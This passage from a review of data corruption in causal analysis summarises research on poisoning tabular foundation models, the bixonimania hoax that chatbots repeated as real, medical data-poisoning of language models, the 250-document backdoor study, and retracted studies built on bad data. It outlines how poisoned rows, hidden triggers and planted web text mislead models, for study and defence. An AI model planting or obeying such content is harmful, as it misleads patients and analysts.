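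A larger mismatch occurs when the analyst's problem lies outside the simulated worlds. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, CausalPFN's average error was 0.21 on data that met its assumptions and about 0.5 on two kinds of data with hidden confounding. Do-PFN, which was trained on a broader mix of worlds, had an error of about 0.36 on the data that met CausalPFN's assumptions and 0.37 on one of the two confounded kinds. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) argue in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* that this kind of model obscures which assumptions it relies on for a given dataset. A conventional analyst has to write down an adjustment formula, which makes some of those assumptions visible.

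Running a conventional estimator such as AIPW on the same file helps to distinguish a mismatched prior from false rows in the context. AIPW does not share the network's prior, so a large disagreement between the two estimates may point to a mismatch. If the context contains false rows, both methods use them and may well agree on the false effect.

### One false row in the context

The most direct evidence on corrupted context comes from prediction rather than causal inference. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested TabPFN and a similar network called TabICL on 30 public datasets with two possible outcomes. The networks had to predict the outcomes of 1,480 target rows from contexts of at most 2,400 other rows. The study replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target row, labelled with the wrong outcome. In a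 control arm, it replaced the same rows with the same copies but gave them the true label.

One wrongly labelled copy flipped, on average, 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Two copies flipped 79% and 90%, and three flipped 94% and 97%. Copies with the true label flipped only one target row in the whole experiment, so the wrong label, not the presence of a copy, caused the damage. One correctly labelled copy also corrected about 80% of the predictions that had been wrong.

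Results for individual datasets varied widely around the averages. One false copy flipped every prediction in a dataset of brain recordings and none in a dataset of pulsars. An exact duplicate with the true label also offered some protection. Seventeen target rows already had such a duplicate in the context, and one false copy flipped none of their predictions.

Predictions for other rows hardly changed. Alparslan measured them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average, so an operator who watched only overall performance would see nothing unusual.

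#### How the copy works inside each network

TabPFN makes its final decision by a weighted vote of the context rows. The weights depend on the row being classified and add up to 1, and a label's predicted probability is the total weight of the context rows with that label. The table shows the average vote for the predictions that flipped.

| Weight in the vote | One false copy | Three false copies |
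|---|---|---|
| The copies themselves | 31% | 72% |
| Genuine rows with the wrong label | 45% | 24% |
| Rows with the true label | 23% | 4% |

A single copy usually had more weight than any other row but rarely had a majority alone. Before the attack, genuine rows with the wrong label had only 11% of the vote in these cases, and the copy raised their share about fourfold. Three copies could usually win the vote by themselves.

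TabICL represents each row as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and a small network turns the target's arrow into a prediction. When one false copy flipped a target's prediction, it turned the target's arrow roughly 39 degrees towards the average direction of the wrong class, while the class averages barely moved. Before the attack, about one of the target's 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong class's label, and afterwards about 21 did. These measurements describe what changed inside the networks, but Alparslan did not intervene on the internal steps, so the study does not prove that these changes caused the flips.

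#### Ordinary models have the same weakness

Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. One false copy flipped 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) and 1.8% for logistic regression. Logistic regression has only a few coefficients, all fitted to the whole dataset, so one row can barely change them. However, it was also the least accurate model on clean data. The comparison is limited because Alparslan chose datasets on which the two pretrained networks do well and ran every model at its default settings.

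Reading data at prediction time changes when an attack can happen. A conventional model learns from a file that someone has usually assembled and checked beforehand. A PFN can read a live database table, so a false row takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. Nobody could then reproduce the prediction from the remaining table. For this reason, Alparslan recommends logging the context used for each prediction and limiting who can write to the table.

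Alparslan's third recommendation is to search the context for exact duplicates of the row being predicted before every prediction. This found every false copy in the experiment and flagged only 2% of rows when there was no attack. It would miss a copy with one slightly altered value. It would also do little to protect estimates of an average effect, because false records can shift an average without resembling any particular person's record.

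### From one prediction to an average effect

Flipping one patient's prediction can leave the ATE almost unchanged. Suppose a network estimates the ATE for the hospital's 1,000 patients by averaging its predicted differences between treatment and no treatment. When one copy flipped a prediction in TabPFN, the probability of the wrong outcome rose by about 65 percentage points. If a copy did that to one patient's predicted outcome on the drug and affected nobody else, the ATE would move by 65/1,000, or 0.065 points. A false effect of 5 points would take about 77 copies, each aimed at a different patient, compared with ten false records in the AIPW analysis.

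The assumption that nobody else is affected may be wrong, and Alparslan's measurements can't show whether it is, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the rows. If a false record lowered the predicted mortality on the drug by 1 point for every patient, the ranking would stay the same, but the ATE would move by 1 point, about 15 times as far as from the single flipped prediction.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave earlier or similar versions of the two networks a context of 2,000 records of internet traffic and relabelled some attacks as harmless. With 5% of labels corrupted, accuracy was 99.9% for TabPFN and 99.1% for TabICL. But accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls, so this study too could have missed a shift in the predictions that matters for an average.

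Nassiri and colleagues had far more success with a hidden signal. They gave ten of the 2,000 context rows an extreme value in certain columns and labelled them harmless. When they later put the same value into malicious records, TabPFN classed 96% of them as harmless and TabICL 99.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. A treatment is also a column, but ten false rows seem unlikely to teach a network a false effect for a common treatment, because hundreds of genuine rows show what happens to people who receive it. A false effect is more plausible for a rare treatment, where the false rows would make up much of the evidence. Nassiri and colleagues also filled up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows that resembled the opposite class, and accuracy did not fall systematically. However, they tested only one way of selecting true records, and it did not target a treatment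 effect.

An analyst usually estimates causal effects for patients who are already in the file, so the context contains each patient's true record for the treatment they received. The genuine duplicates in Alparslan's experiment suggest that such a record would limit the effect of a single false copy. But every causal comparison also needs a prediction for the treatment the patient did not receive, and there is no true record for that treatment.

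### What nobody seems to have tested

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a causal foundation model on context with planted, altered or selectively missing records. The review by Stith and colleagues covers work on these models' reliability, including biased priors, overly narrow intervals and variables measured after treatment, but lists no such test.

Several nearby experiments answer different questions:

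- *Do-PFN* (2025), the paper that introduced that model, reports that random noise lowers its accuracy and that more data partly restores it. Random noise has no preferred direction, whereas false records may all push the effect the same way.
- *MediPFN* (2026) introduces a network that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Its stress tests vary the sample size, the noise in the outcome and the mechanism that generates the data.
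- *Use What You Know* corrupts information about which variables cause which, a separate input that its model can accept, and leaves the rows alone.
- *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does corrupt the context, for example by flipping the labels of the most central rows, but it studies prediction. Alparslan summarises the loss in overall performance from that attack as a few percentage points.

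Work in related fields shows that such a test is feasible. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) studies networks that learn from simulations to estimate the parameters of scientific models. Its experiments use Huber's contamination model and replace up to half of the observations on average. A causal version could start with a clean simulated dataset, add Kim's worst records to the context, and compare the model's ATE estimates before and after. The test would be quick because a PFN needs no refitting. At CausalPFN's 18 seconds per run, an auditor, or an attacker with a copy of the model, could try 1,000 sets of false records in about five hours on an ordinary processor.

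Developers might also prepare a network for bad data by simulating it. In *TaskBridge* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in tables, researchers replaced up to 7% of the normal context rows with anomalies. Performance generally fell, but a network pretrained on contaminated data held up best under the heavier contamination. *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (2026) reports better accuracy when developers built faults, such as values wrongly set to zero, into the simulated worlds instead of adding them only at the end. Those faults are random, however. Even training on deliberate corruption could at best teach a network to report a wider interval, because a corrupted file can look exactly like an accurate one.

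### What learned sensitivity bounds protect against

One new tool does replace a single answer with a range, but it deals with a different threat. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a PFN to carry out sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding. The analyst chooses a number Γ, which limits how strong a hidden confounder U may be. The bounds are the smallest and largest effects in any world that respects this limit and also satisfies

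Σ P(x, u, t, y) = P_observed(x, t, y)

where the sum runs over the possible values u of the hidden confounder (an integral if U is continuous). Conventional methods solve a new optimisation problem whenever the analyst changes the dataset or Γ. The network learned from simulated examples with known bounds and returns them in one pass, so an analyst can quickly try many values of Γ.

These bounds protect against hidden confounding but not against false records, because the equation allows only worlds that reproduce the observed data exactly. It excludes, for example, a world in which ten of the recorded survivors had actually died.

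In one common version of the method, Γ is the largest factor by which the hidden confounder can multiply or divide a patient's odds of getting the drug. For the faulty hospital file, when Γ is 1, which means no hidden confounding, both bounds equal the false estimate of −5 percentage points. With Γ at 1.5, exact bounds would run from −8.3 to −1.6 points, and they would not reach zero until Γ was about 1.8. The example has no hidden confounder, so an analyst who knew the hospital well might correctly rule out one of that strength and conclude that the drug saves lives.

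## Language models that repeat causal claims from false text

People also ask language models such as ChatGPT causal questions, often without supplying any data. Someone with sore eyelids might ask whether blue light from a screen is the cause. The model doesn't estimate an effect by comparing treated and untreated groups, or compute a standard error, but writes sentences that fit the text it learned from or the web pages it has just looked up. If those texts contain the claim that blue light causes sore eyelids, the answer probably will too.

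False text can therefore support a false causal claim without any false records. In the hospital example, a formula turned ten wrong rows into an effect of five percentage points, whereas someone writing a fake article can simply state the effect and add a p-value. A reader who finds the claim in an article and then gets it from a chatbot may also mistake one source for two.

### Two routes into an answer

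A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log q(next token | the text before it), which has the same form as the penalty for a prior-data fitted network. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which then stay fixed, so a new web page can affect them only if a developer collects it and trains the model further, which usually takes months.

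Retrieval is much faster. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's context, which the model uses to write its answer. The model's parameters don't change, just as TabPFN's don't when it is given a table. A page posted in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon, and its influence ends when the page comes down or the search engine ranks better pages above it.

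The model may also be guessing. If a term was not in its training data, it may generate a plausible definition because the question implies that the term means something.

A researcher can tell to some extent whether an answer comes from training data, retrieval or guessing. Repeating the question with web search switched off removes retrieval as a source. Asking about a second invented term that has never appeared online shows how often the model guesses. If an answer changes within days of a page going up or coming down, retrieval is the likely reason.

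### The invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania. Its symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that few of her students knew where language models get their information, and she wanted an example they could trace from start to finish. Developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web, so she put her material where Common Crawl's software would find it. She expected a few blog posts to be too few to matter, and a filter to stop the rest of the material.

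According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the campaign consisted of two blog posts on the website Medium and two preprints, which are research papers posted before peer review. The first blog post appeared in mid-March. The first preprint, on detecting the disease with machine learning, followed on 26 April, and the second on 6 May. The preprints' lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, is fictional, and his name translates roughly as "lying loser".

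The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), contains the causal claim. It describes a randomised trial that never took place, in which one group spent up to 12 hours a day under blue light for four weeks. Pigmentation around the eyes supposedly rose by 15% in that group and by less than 2% in the control group (p < 0.001), and the abstract concludes that blue light has a "causative role".

Osmanovic Thunström left plenty of clues. The methods section describes the participants as "made-up", and the funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Someone who missed the jokes could still have checked the science:

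- The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red.
- Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin from I to VI, but these participants have types such as Q and Z.
- The table of baseline characteristics already shows a large difference in symptoms between the groups (7 against 4 on a ten-point scale), which random assignment would rarely produce.
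- Two of the references have bixonimania in their titles and carry the date 2023, a year before she made up the word.

Within weeks, chatbots began to describe the disease as real. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* adds that Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist and that Perplexity, an AI search engine, put the prevalence at one in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the diagnosis.

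Smithsonian magazine notes that some of these answers came from questions that named the disease and others from questions about discoloured eyelids. The second kind is more worrying because the user has not suggested the answer. But when Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

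### From the preprint to a journal

Human readers also failed to catch the claim. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes at an Indian hospital. The paper, published that November in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light and cites a reference for it.

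The sentence about bixonimania comes right after Banchhor and colleagues conclude that long screen time contributes to dark circles. In their data, patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, those with moderate ones 5.3 hours and those with severe ones 6.6 hours (p = 0.004). But the severe group had only 11 patients, and the comparison did not adjust for age, sleep or anything else that might affect both screen use and skin. The fake trial therefore made a weak correlation in real data look as if it had experimental support.

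Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. She did not describe a controlled comparison to support this. Her explanation would fit a remark by Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School in *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an account of the case in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Omar says that language models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like a medical study than when it looks like a social media post.

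The journal retracted the paper at the end of March 2026, after a reporter for Nature contacted it. Nature published its feature on the hoax on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024) for fabricated content. The preprint had been online for almost two years.

### Did the models learn it or look it up?

The dates suggest that the first answers came from retrieval rather than training, although Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how text gets into training data and much of the coverage describes it that way. To Vima dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, 13 days before the first preprint appeared. Only the blog posts can have been its source, and they were about four weeks old. A developer would have had very little time to collect the new text, train a model on it and release the result, but Copilot was part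 of Microsoft's search engine and could look pages up. A guess is less likely, at least for Gemini, because its answer gave the same cause as the fake material.

Training may have contributed later. Both American magazines write that chatbots might still have suggested the disease in 2025, by which time developers could have trained new models on pages that mentioned it. Nobody seems to have repeated the questions at intervals with web search switched off, which would have helped to separate the effects of training from those of web search.

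The answers had changed by the spring of 2026. When Nature was preparing its feature, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. After the feature appeared, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and itchy eyes. None mentioned bixonimania, and all three replied that it was not a real disease when asked directly. About a month after the feature, when the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT, it did not recognise the word and suggested that it might be a typing error or a joke.

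These two replies may have different origins. A model that calls the disease a hoax is probably drawing on text about the hoax, most likely found through a search. A model that fails to identify the word probably did not search, and its reply shows no sign that it learned the false claim in training. That would be mild evidence that four short texts and a citation had little effect on that model's parameters, though this is only one reply from one version of ChatGPT.

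Dozens of news articles about bixonimania now outnumber the original posts, so even a system that repeats whatever it finds would now identify it as fake. The corrected answers therefore don't show that the systems have become better at spotting false medical claims. A false claim that nobody has exposed has no such articles to counter it.

### False medical text in training data

In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues directly tested how corrupted training text affects language models. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the study for a US health agency. The researchers replaced a small part of The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used, with false medical articles written by an AI system. TechSpot reports that the attack covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery.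 The researchers then compared models trained on the corrupted text with models trained on the original.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the training text, or one token in 100,000, increased harmful completions by 4.8%. A completion is the text a model writes when it continues a prompt. The increase is modest, and harmful medical completions include bad advice of every kind as well as false causal claims, but an attacker needs to replace very little text to produce it.

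False text that makes up a tiny share of a collection can be a much larger share of the text on one subject. Suppose a collection has 100 billion tokens, 10 million of them about one vaccine. Replacing 0.001% of the collection with false text replaces one million tokens. If those all come from the text about the vaccine, a tenth of what the model reads about it is false. Rare treatments in a table are vulnerable for the same reason.

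The corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Benchmark questions come from a separate source and have correct answers, unlike held-out records from a corrupted file. The benchmarks most likely didn't reveal the damage because they cover all of medicine and include very few questions about the few subjects under attack. A benchmark with more questions on those subjects would have a better chance of revealing it, but its writers would need to know which claims to test.

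NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, says attackers can also get such text into a training collection by hiding a fake article in the code of a web page. Visitors see nothing unusual, but the software that gathers training text copies the article with the rest of the page. The team's example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

#### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

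Because benchmarks missed the problem, Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer as the model produces it. Their screen uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical knowledge as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The screen identifies the medical relationships stated in an answer and flags the answer if any of them is missing from the graph.

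In a simulation, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content from corrupted models. About one in five of its alarms was false. The share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The screen doesn't need access to the model's training data or parameters, and according to NYU Langone, it runs on consumer hardware in close to real time.

The screen would presumably have flagged bixonimania at once, because no medical database contained the disease in April 2024. It can catch a false link between two real things just as easily, as long as the graph is sound. But curators update these graphs from the published literature, and if a curator had added the claim from Banchhor and colleagues' paper before the retraction, the screen would have approved it. The screen will also flag true discoveries that haven't yet been added to the graph, so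 it is more useful for settled questions, such as whether two drugs interact, than for open ones.

#### Corruption after the main training

An attacker can also act later, because many organisations fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes models that researchers fine-tuned on poisoned medical data. These models recommended harmful drug combinations more often and vaccines less often, but again scored about the same on medical benchmarks.

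An attacker who can edit a model directly does not need to corrupt its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's parameters to implant false biomedical facts, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The false facts also affected answers to related questions, while the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. This comes closer than the other experiments to giving a model a specific false belief. The threat differs from data poisoning because the attacker must be able to alter the model and then get people to use the altered copy.

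### What the 250-document study found

A much-quoted result seems to imply that planting a false claim takes only a few hundred documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, which gave the largest models over 20 times as much as the smallest. Some of the smaller models were trained on half or twice the standard amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

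Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to produce a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. To measure it, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculated how much the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text rose. A rise of 50 already means the output is noticeably garbled.

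With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on their number rather than their share. Likewise, when the team fine-tuned an existing model in later experiments to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

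The main experiment taught these models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and a second taught them to switch from English to German. None of the models learned to assert anything false about the world. Anthropic describes the attacks as simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviours.

A false claim would likely be harder to plant than a trigger phrase. The trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, where gibberish always follows it, so no clean text contradicts the pattern. A claim that vaccines cause some disease has to compete with all the other training text about vaccines, and a larger collection contains more of that text. If so, the attacker would need more documents as the collection grows. For the largest model in the study, 0.001% of the training text, the share that Alber and colleagues replaced, would be about 1,500 documents of the same average length.

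Bixonimania lies somewhere between these cases. The word was as unusual as a trigger phrase, and at first nothing online contradicted the fake posts. False claims about a new drug, a rare disease or a little-known chemical might also involve rare words and have little text contradicting them, so the 250-document result could be a better guide to those claims than to claims about vaccines.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the additional training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, though continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching one. They also did not find out whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples, added during fine-tuning, taught a model called T5 to associate arbitrary words with a negative meaning. Such an association is closer to a false belief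 than gibberish is, but it is still very different from a statement about cause and effect.

Getting text into a training collection is probably the easier part. Souly and colleagues quote an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That is about 270 times the share in the Nature Medicine study.

### When an AI agent analyses the data

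An AI agent is a language model that can open a dataset, write and run code, search the web and report a conclusion, so it can be misled by both false text and the corrupted data described in earlier sections. If it runs AIPW on the hospital network's faulty file, it will find the same false benefit that a human analyst would. If it then searches for published work on the drug and finds a fake trial, it can report that the data and the literature agree.

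An agent could also do better than the formula by checking things that nobody asked it to estimate. Suppose half of the 100 severely ill patients on the drug came from the hospital with the faulty export software. The file then shows no deaths among those 50 patients and ten among the other 50. If the true death rate was 20% in both places, the probability of no deaths among 50 patients would be about 1 in 70,000. An agent that ran only the analysis in its instructions would miss this discrepancy, but one that also broke the figures down by hospital would see it and could ask for the ward's own notes before reporting any effect.

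Even an agent that noticed the gap might explain it away by supposing that the hospital gives the drug earlier or has a better intensive care unit. A language model can easily produce such explanations, and each would make the false effect look more credible, much as the fake trial did for the correlation with screen time.

To measure how reliably agents notice faulty data, a tester would plant known faults in some datasets, leave matching datasets intact, and record whether the agent reports the fault before it states a conclusion. Without the intact datasets, an agent that issued the same warning about every file would get a perfect score. Asking the agent to check a file for errors also makes the test easier than asking only whether a drug works, which is closer to what a busy analyst would type.

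## Documented cases in research

In published research, outsiders often learn only that nobody can vouch for the data, whereas a tester who plants faults in a dataset knows which records are false. The four cases in the table differ in how much has been established about the fault. None is a proven attack on a causal machine-learning model and, unlike bixonimania, none was staged as a test.

| Case | Claim | Method | Fault |
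|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere study, 2020 | Causal in practice: a drug raises deaths from COVID-19 | Conventional regression and matching | Nobody outside the company could check the records |
| Ivermectin reviews, 2021 | Causal: a drug prevents or treats COVID-19 | Weighted averages of trials | One trial had plagiarised text and anomalous data |
| Materials paper, 2024 | Causal: an AI tool speeds up discovery | Conventional comparison of researchers | The university has no confidence in the data |
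| Civil-war forecasts, 2016–2019 | Predictive: complex models forecast wars better | Flexible models | The test data gave away the answers |

The only case that used flexible models was about prediction, and the three causal claims came from conventional statistics. Each case therefore documents only part of how bad data leads to a trusted conclusion.

### A registry that nobody could inspect

In May 2020 many doctors were treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) analysed 96,032 hospital patients from a registry owned by the company Surgisphere. Of the patients on hydroxychloroquine alone, 18.0% died, compared with 9.3% of the control group. After adjustment, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 1.34, with a 95% interval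 from 1.22 to 1.46.

The result passed the usual checks, but they all relied on data from the registry itself. Matching patients by propensity score gave a consistent answer. In a sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding, an unrecorded risk factor present in half the treated patients would have needed a hazard ratio of 1.5 to make the result non-significant. The groups also looked alike at the start, with low blood oxygen in 10.7% of patients on hydroxychloroquine and 9.5% of the controls, so there was little sign that doctors had given the drug mainly to sicker patients.

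Mehra and colleagues warned readers not to infer cause and effect but also advised against using hydroxychloroquine outside clinical trials. Within days, the World Health Organization paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial, the British regulator asked for a pause in all trials of the drug, and France changed its treatment advice.

Watson, Adler and colleagues (2020), in *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity*, raised ten objections without seeing any patient records. Several came from comparing the paper with outside figures. The registry listed more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded. Its African hospitals would have treated nearly a quarter of the continent's COVID-19 cases, all with equipment that could detect a few seconds of disturbed heart rhythm. The average dose was 100 mg a day above the American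 recommendation, although two thirds of the patients were in North America. Some confidence intervals were also too narrow. The interval for Australia would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper reported.

Surgisphere blamed the Australian figures on one Asian hospital it had misclassified. The Lancet then published a correction that replaced an appendix table and left the findings unchanged. In The BMJ's *Covid-19*, a news report on the letter and its 146 signatories, Watson objected that the correction addressed only one of the letter's ten points.

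Doubts about where the data came from led to the paper's retraction. Three of the four authors arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or its audit report, citing confidentiality. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that they could no longer vouch for the data. The original paper had stated that Mehra and Patel had full access to all the data. The retraction did not establish whether the records were invented, altered or partly real.

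The WHO trial had already resumed when the registry study was retracted. The pause began on 25 May and WHO announced its end on 3 June, according to the World Economic Forum's *WHO ‘especially worried’ over Central and South America; hydroxycholoroquine trial resumes* (2020). *COVID-19 therapeutics*, a history of the episode, dates the retraction to 5 June. The retraction removed the evidence that hydroxychloroquine killed patients, but it did not show that the drug helped them. On the same day, the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths. WHO stopped its own hydroxychloroquine arm on 17 June because randomised data from its trial and RECOVERY showed no reduction in mortality, according to WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): Solidarity Trial and hydroxychloroquine* (2020).

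### A withdrawn trial inside an average

Surgisphere's registry had earlier been used to claim that another drug, the parasite treatment ivermectin, reduced deaths from COVID-19. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes an April 2020 preprint in which 0.7% of patients given ivermectin died, compared with 18.6% of the others. Ivermectin became popular as a COVID-19 treatment, and researchers began to combine the small trials of it in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies.

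*Ivermectin under scrutiny* summarises several meta-analyses of ivermectin trials, some of which favoured the drug. Padhy and colleagues found significantly fewer deaths among patients who took it, but rated the evidence as very low in quality. Roman and colleagues found no benefit in patients with mostly mild disease.

In mid-July 2021 the preprint server Research Square withdrew one of the trials behind this literature, an Egyptian study by Elgazzar and colleagues, after receiving evidence of plagiarism and of anomalies in the dataset that a revised version could not reasonably fix. *Correction*, a notice attached to a meta-analysis by Cruciani and colleagues, reports that they submitted their paper in August, the month after the withdrawal, with the Egyptian trial still in it because they did not know it had been withdrawn. They had assessed every trial with a standard checklist for bias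 and had rated the overall evidence as low or very low in certainty. Such checklists mostly cover how researchers ran a trial, for example how they assigned patients to groups, so a trial with false data can still do well on them if it describes an excellent procedure.

The effect of removing one trial depends on its weight. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* reviews four trials that gave the drug to people who did not yet have the disease. Three of them counted laboratory-confirmed infections:

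| Trial | Infected with ivermectin | Infected in the comparison group | Reviewers' rating | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgazzar (Egypt) | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 | Potential fraud | 28% |
| Chahla (Argentina) | 4 of 117 | 25 of 117 | High risk of bias | 33% |
| Seet (Singapore) | 90 of 617 | 85 of 619 | Some concerns | 39% |

The last column comes from applying a standard random-effects calculation to these counts. It gives each trial the weight

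1/(v + τ²)

where v is the trial's own chance variation and τ² is an estimate of how much the true effect differs between trials. When trials disagree as strongly as these do, τ² is large and the weights become nearly equal. The Egyptian trial has 12% of the participants but 28% of the weight. A false trial with a dramatic result also makes the trials disagree more, which raises τ² and with it the share of weight that small trials get.

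With all three trials, the average risk of infection is 64% lower with ivermectin. Without the Egyptian trial, where fraud is suspected, it is still 56% lower, though both intervals include no effect. The apparent benefit remains because the average still includes the Argentine trial, which the reviewers also distrusted. Removing that trial too leaves only the Singapore trial, where the infection rate was slightly higher with ivermectin. In this example, removing the Egyptian trial alone does not correct the average, because the other trials' weaknesses bias it in the same direction.

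*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ivermectin for treatment of COVID-19* later concluded that treatment with the drug does not reduce deaths or the need for mechanical ventilation. The review could probably also draw on newer trials, so the withdrawal of one study is unlikely to explain the whole change.

### A study whose fault is still confidential

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The AI tool was the treatment in this study, and the estimate of its effect came from conventional statistics.

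The paper had not passed peer review, but it spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists coverage in The Economist and The Wall Street Journal, and references by the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, came to doubt the work and reported their concerns to MIT, which reviewed it internally in early 2025.

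MIT's statement *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) says the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT first directed the student to ask the preprint archive to mark the paper as withdrawn. When that did not work, MIT made the request itself. The archive removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note to *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an Atlantic podcast episode about the study.

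Privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing what its review found, so the public does not know whether the problem was invented records, altered records or something else. The study rested on a single dataset, so no one outside the review can remove the suspect data and recalculate the result, as they could with a meta-analysis. With the paper disavowed, how much AI speeds up materials research is as uncertain as it was before the paper appeared. Acemoglu and Autor went public because the paper was already influencing projections about AI and science. A forecaster who had used the 44% figure would need to find every calculation that depended on it.

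### When the test data give away the answer

Civil-war forecasting is the best documented of the four cases because the researchers shared their code and data. The fault was leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Leakage usually inflates a model's test score.

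They distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The training and test data mix, for example because the same record appears in both.
- An input gives away the outcome. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether a patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from the cases that the scientific claim is about. One study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested its model on further observations of patients from the training data.

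Leakage can invalidate a held-out test even when every record in the file is true. Everyone in the blood-pressure study, for example, may have had exactly the illness and the prescriptions recorded for them.

#### How a forest forecast wars from filled-in blanks

A 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest predicted the outbreak of civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of their work with more technical detail, reconstructed what had happened:

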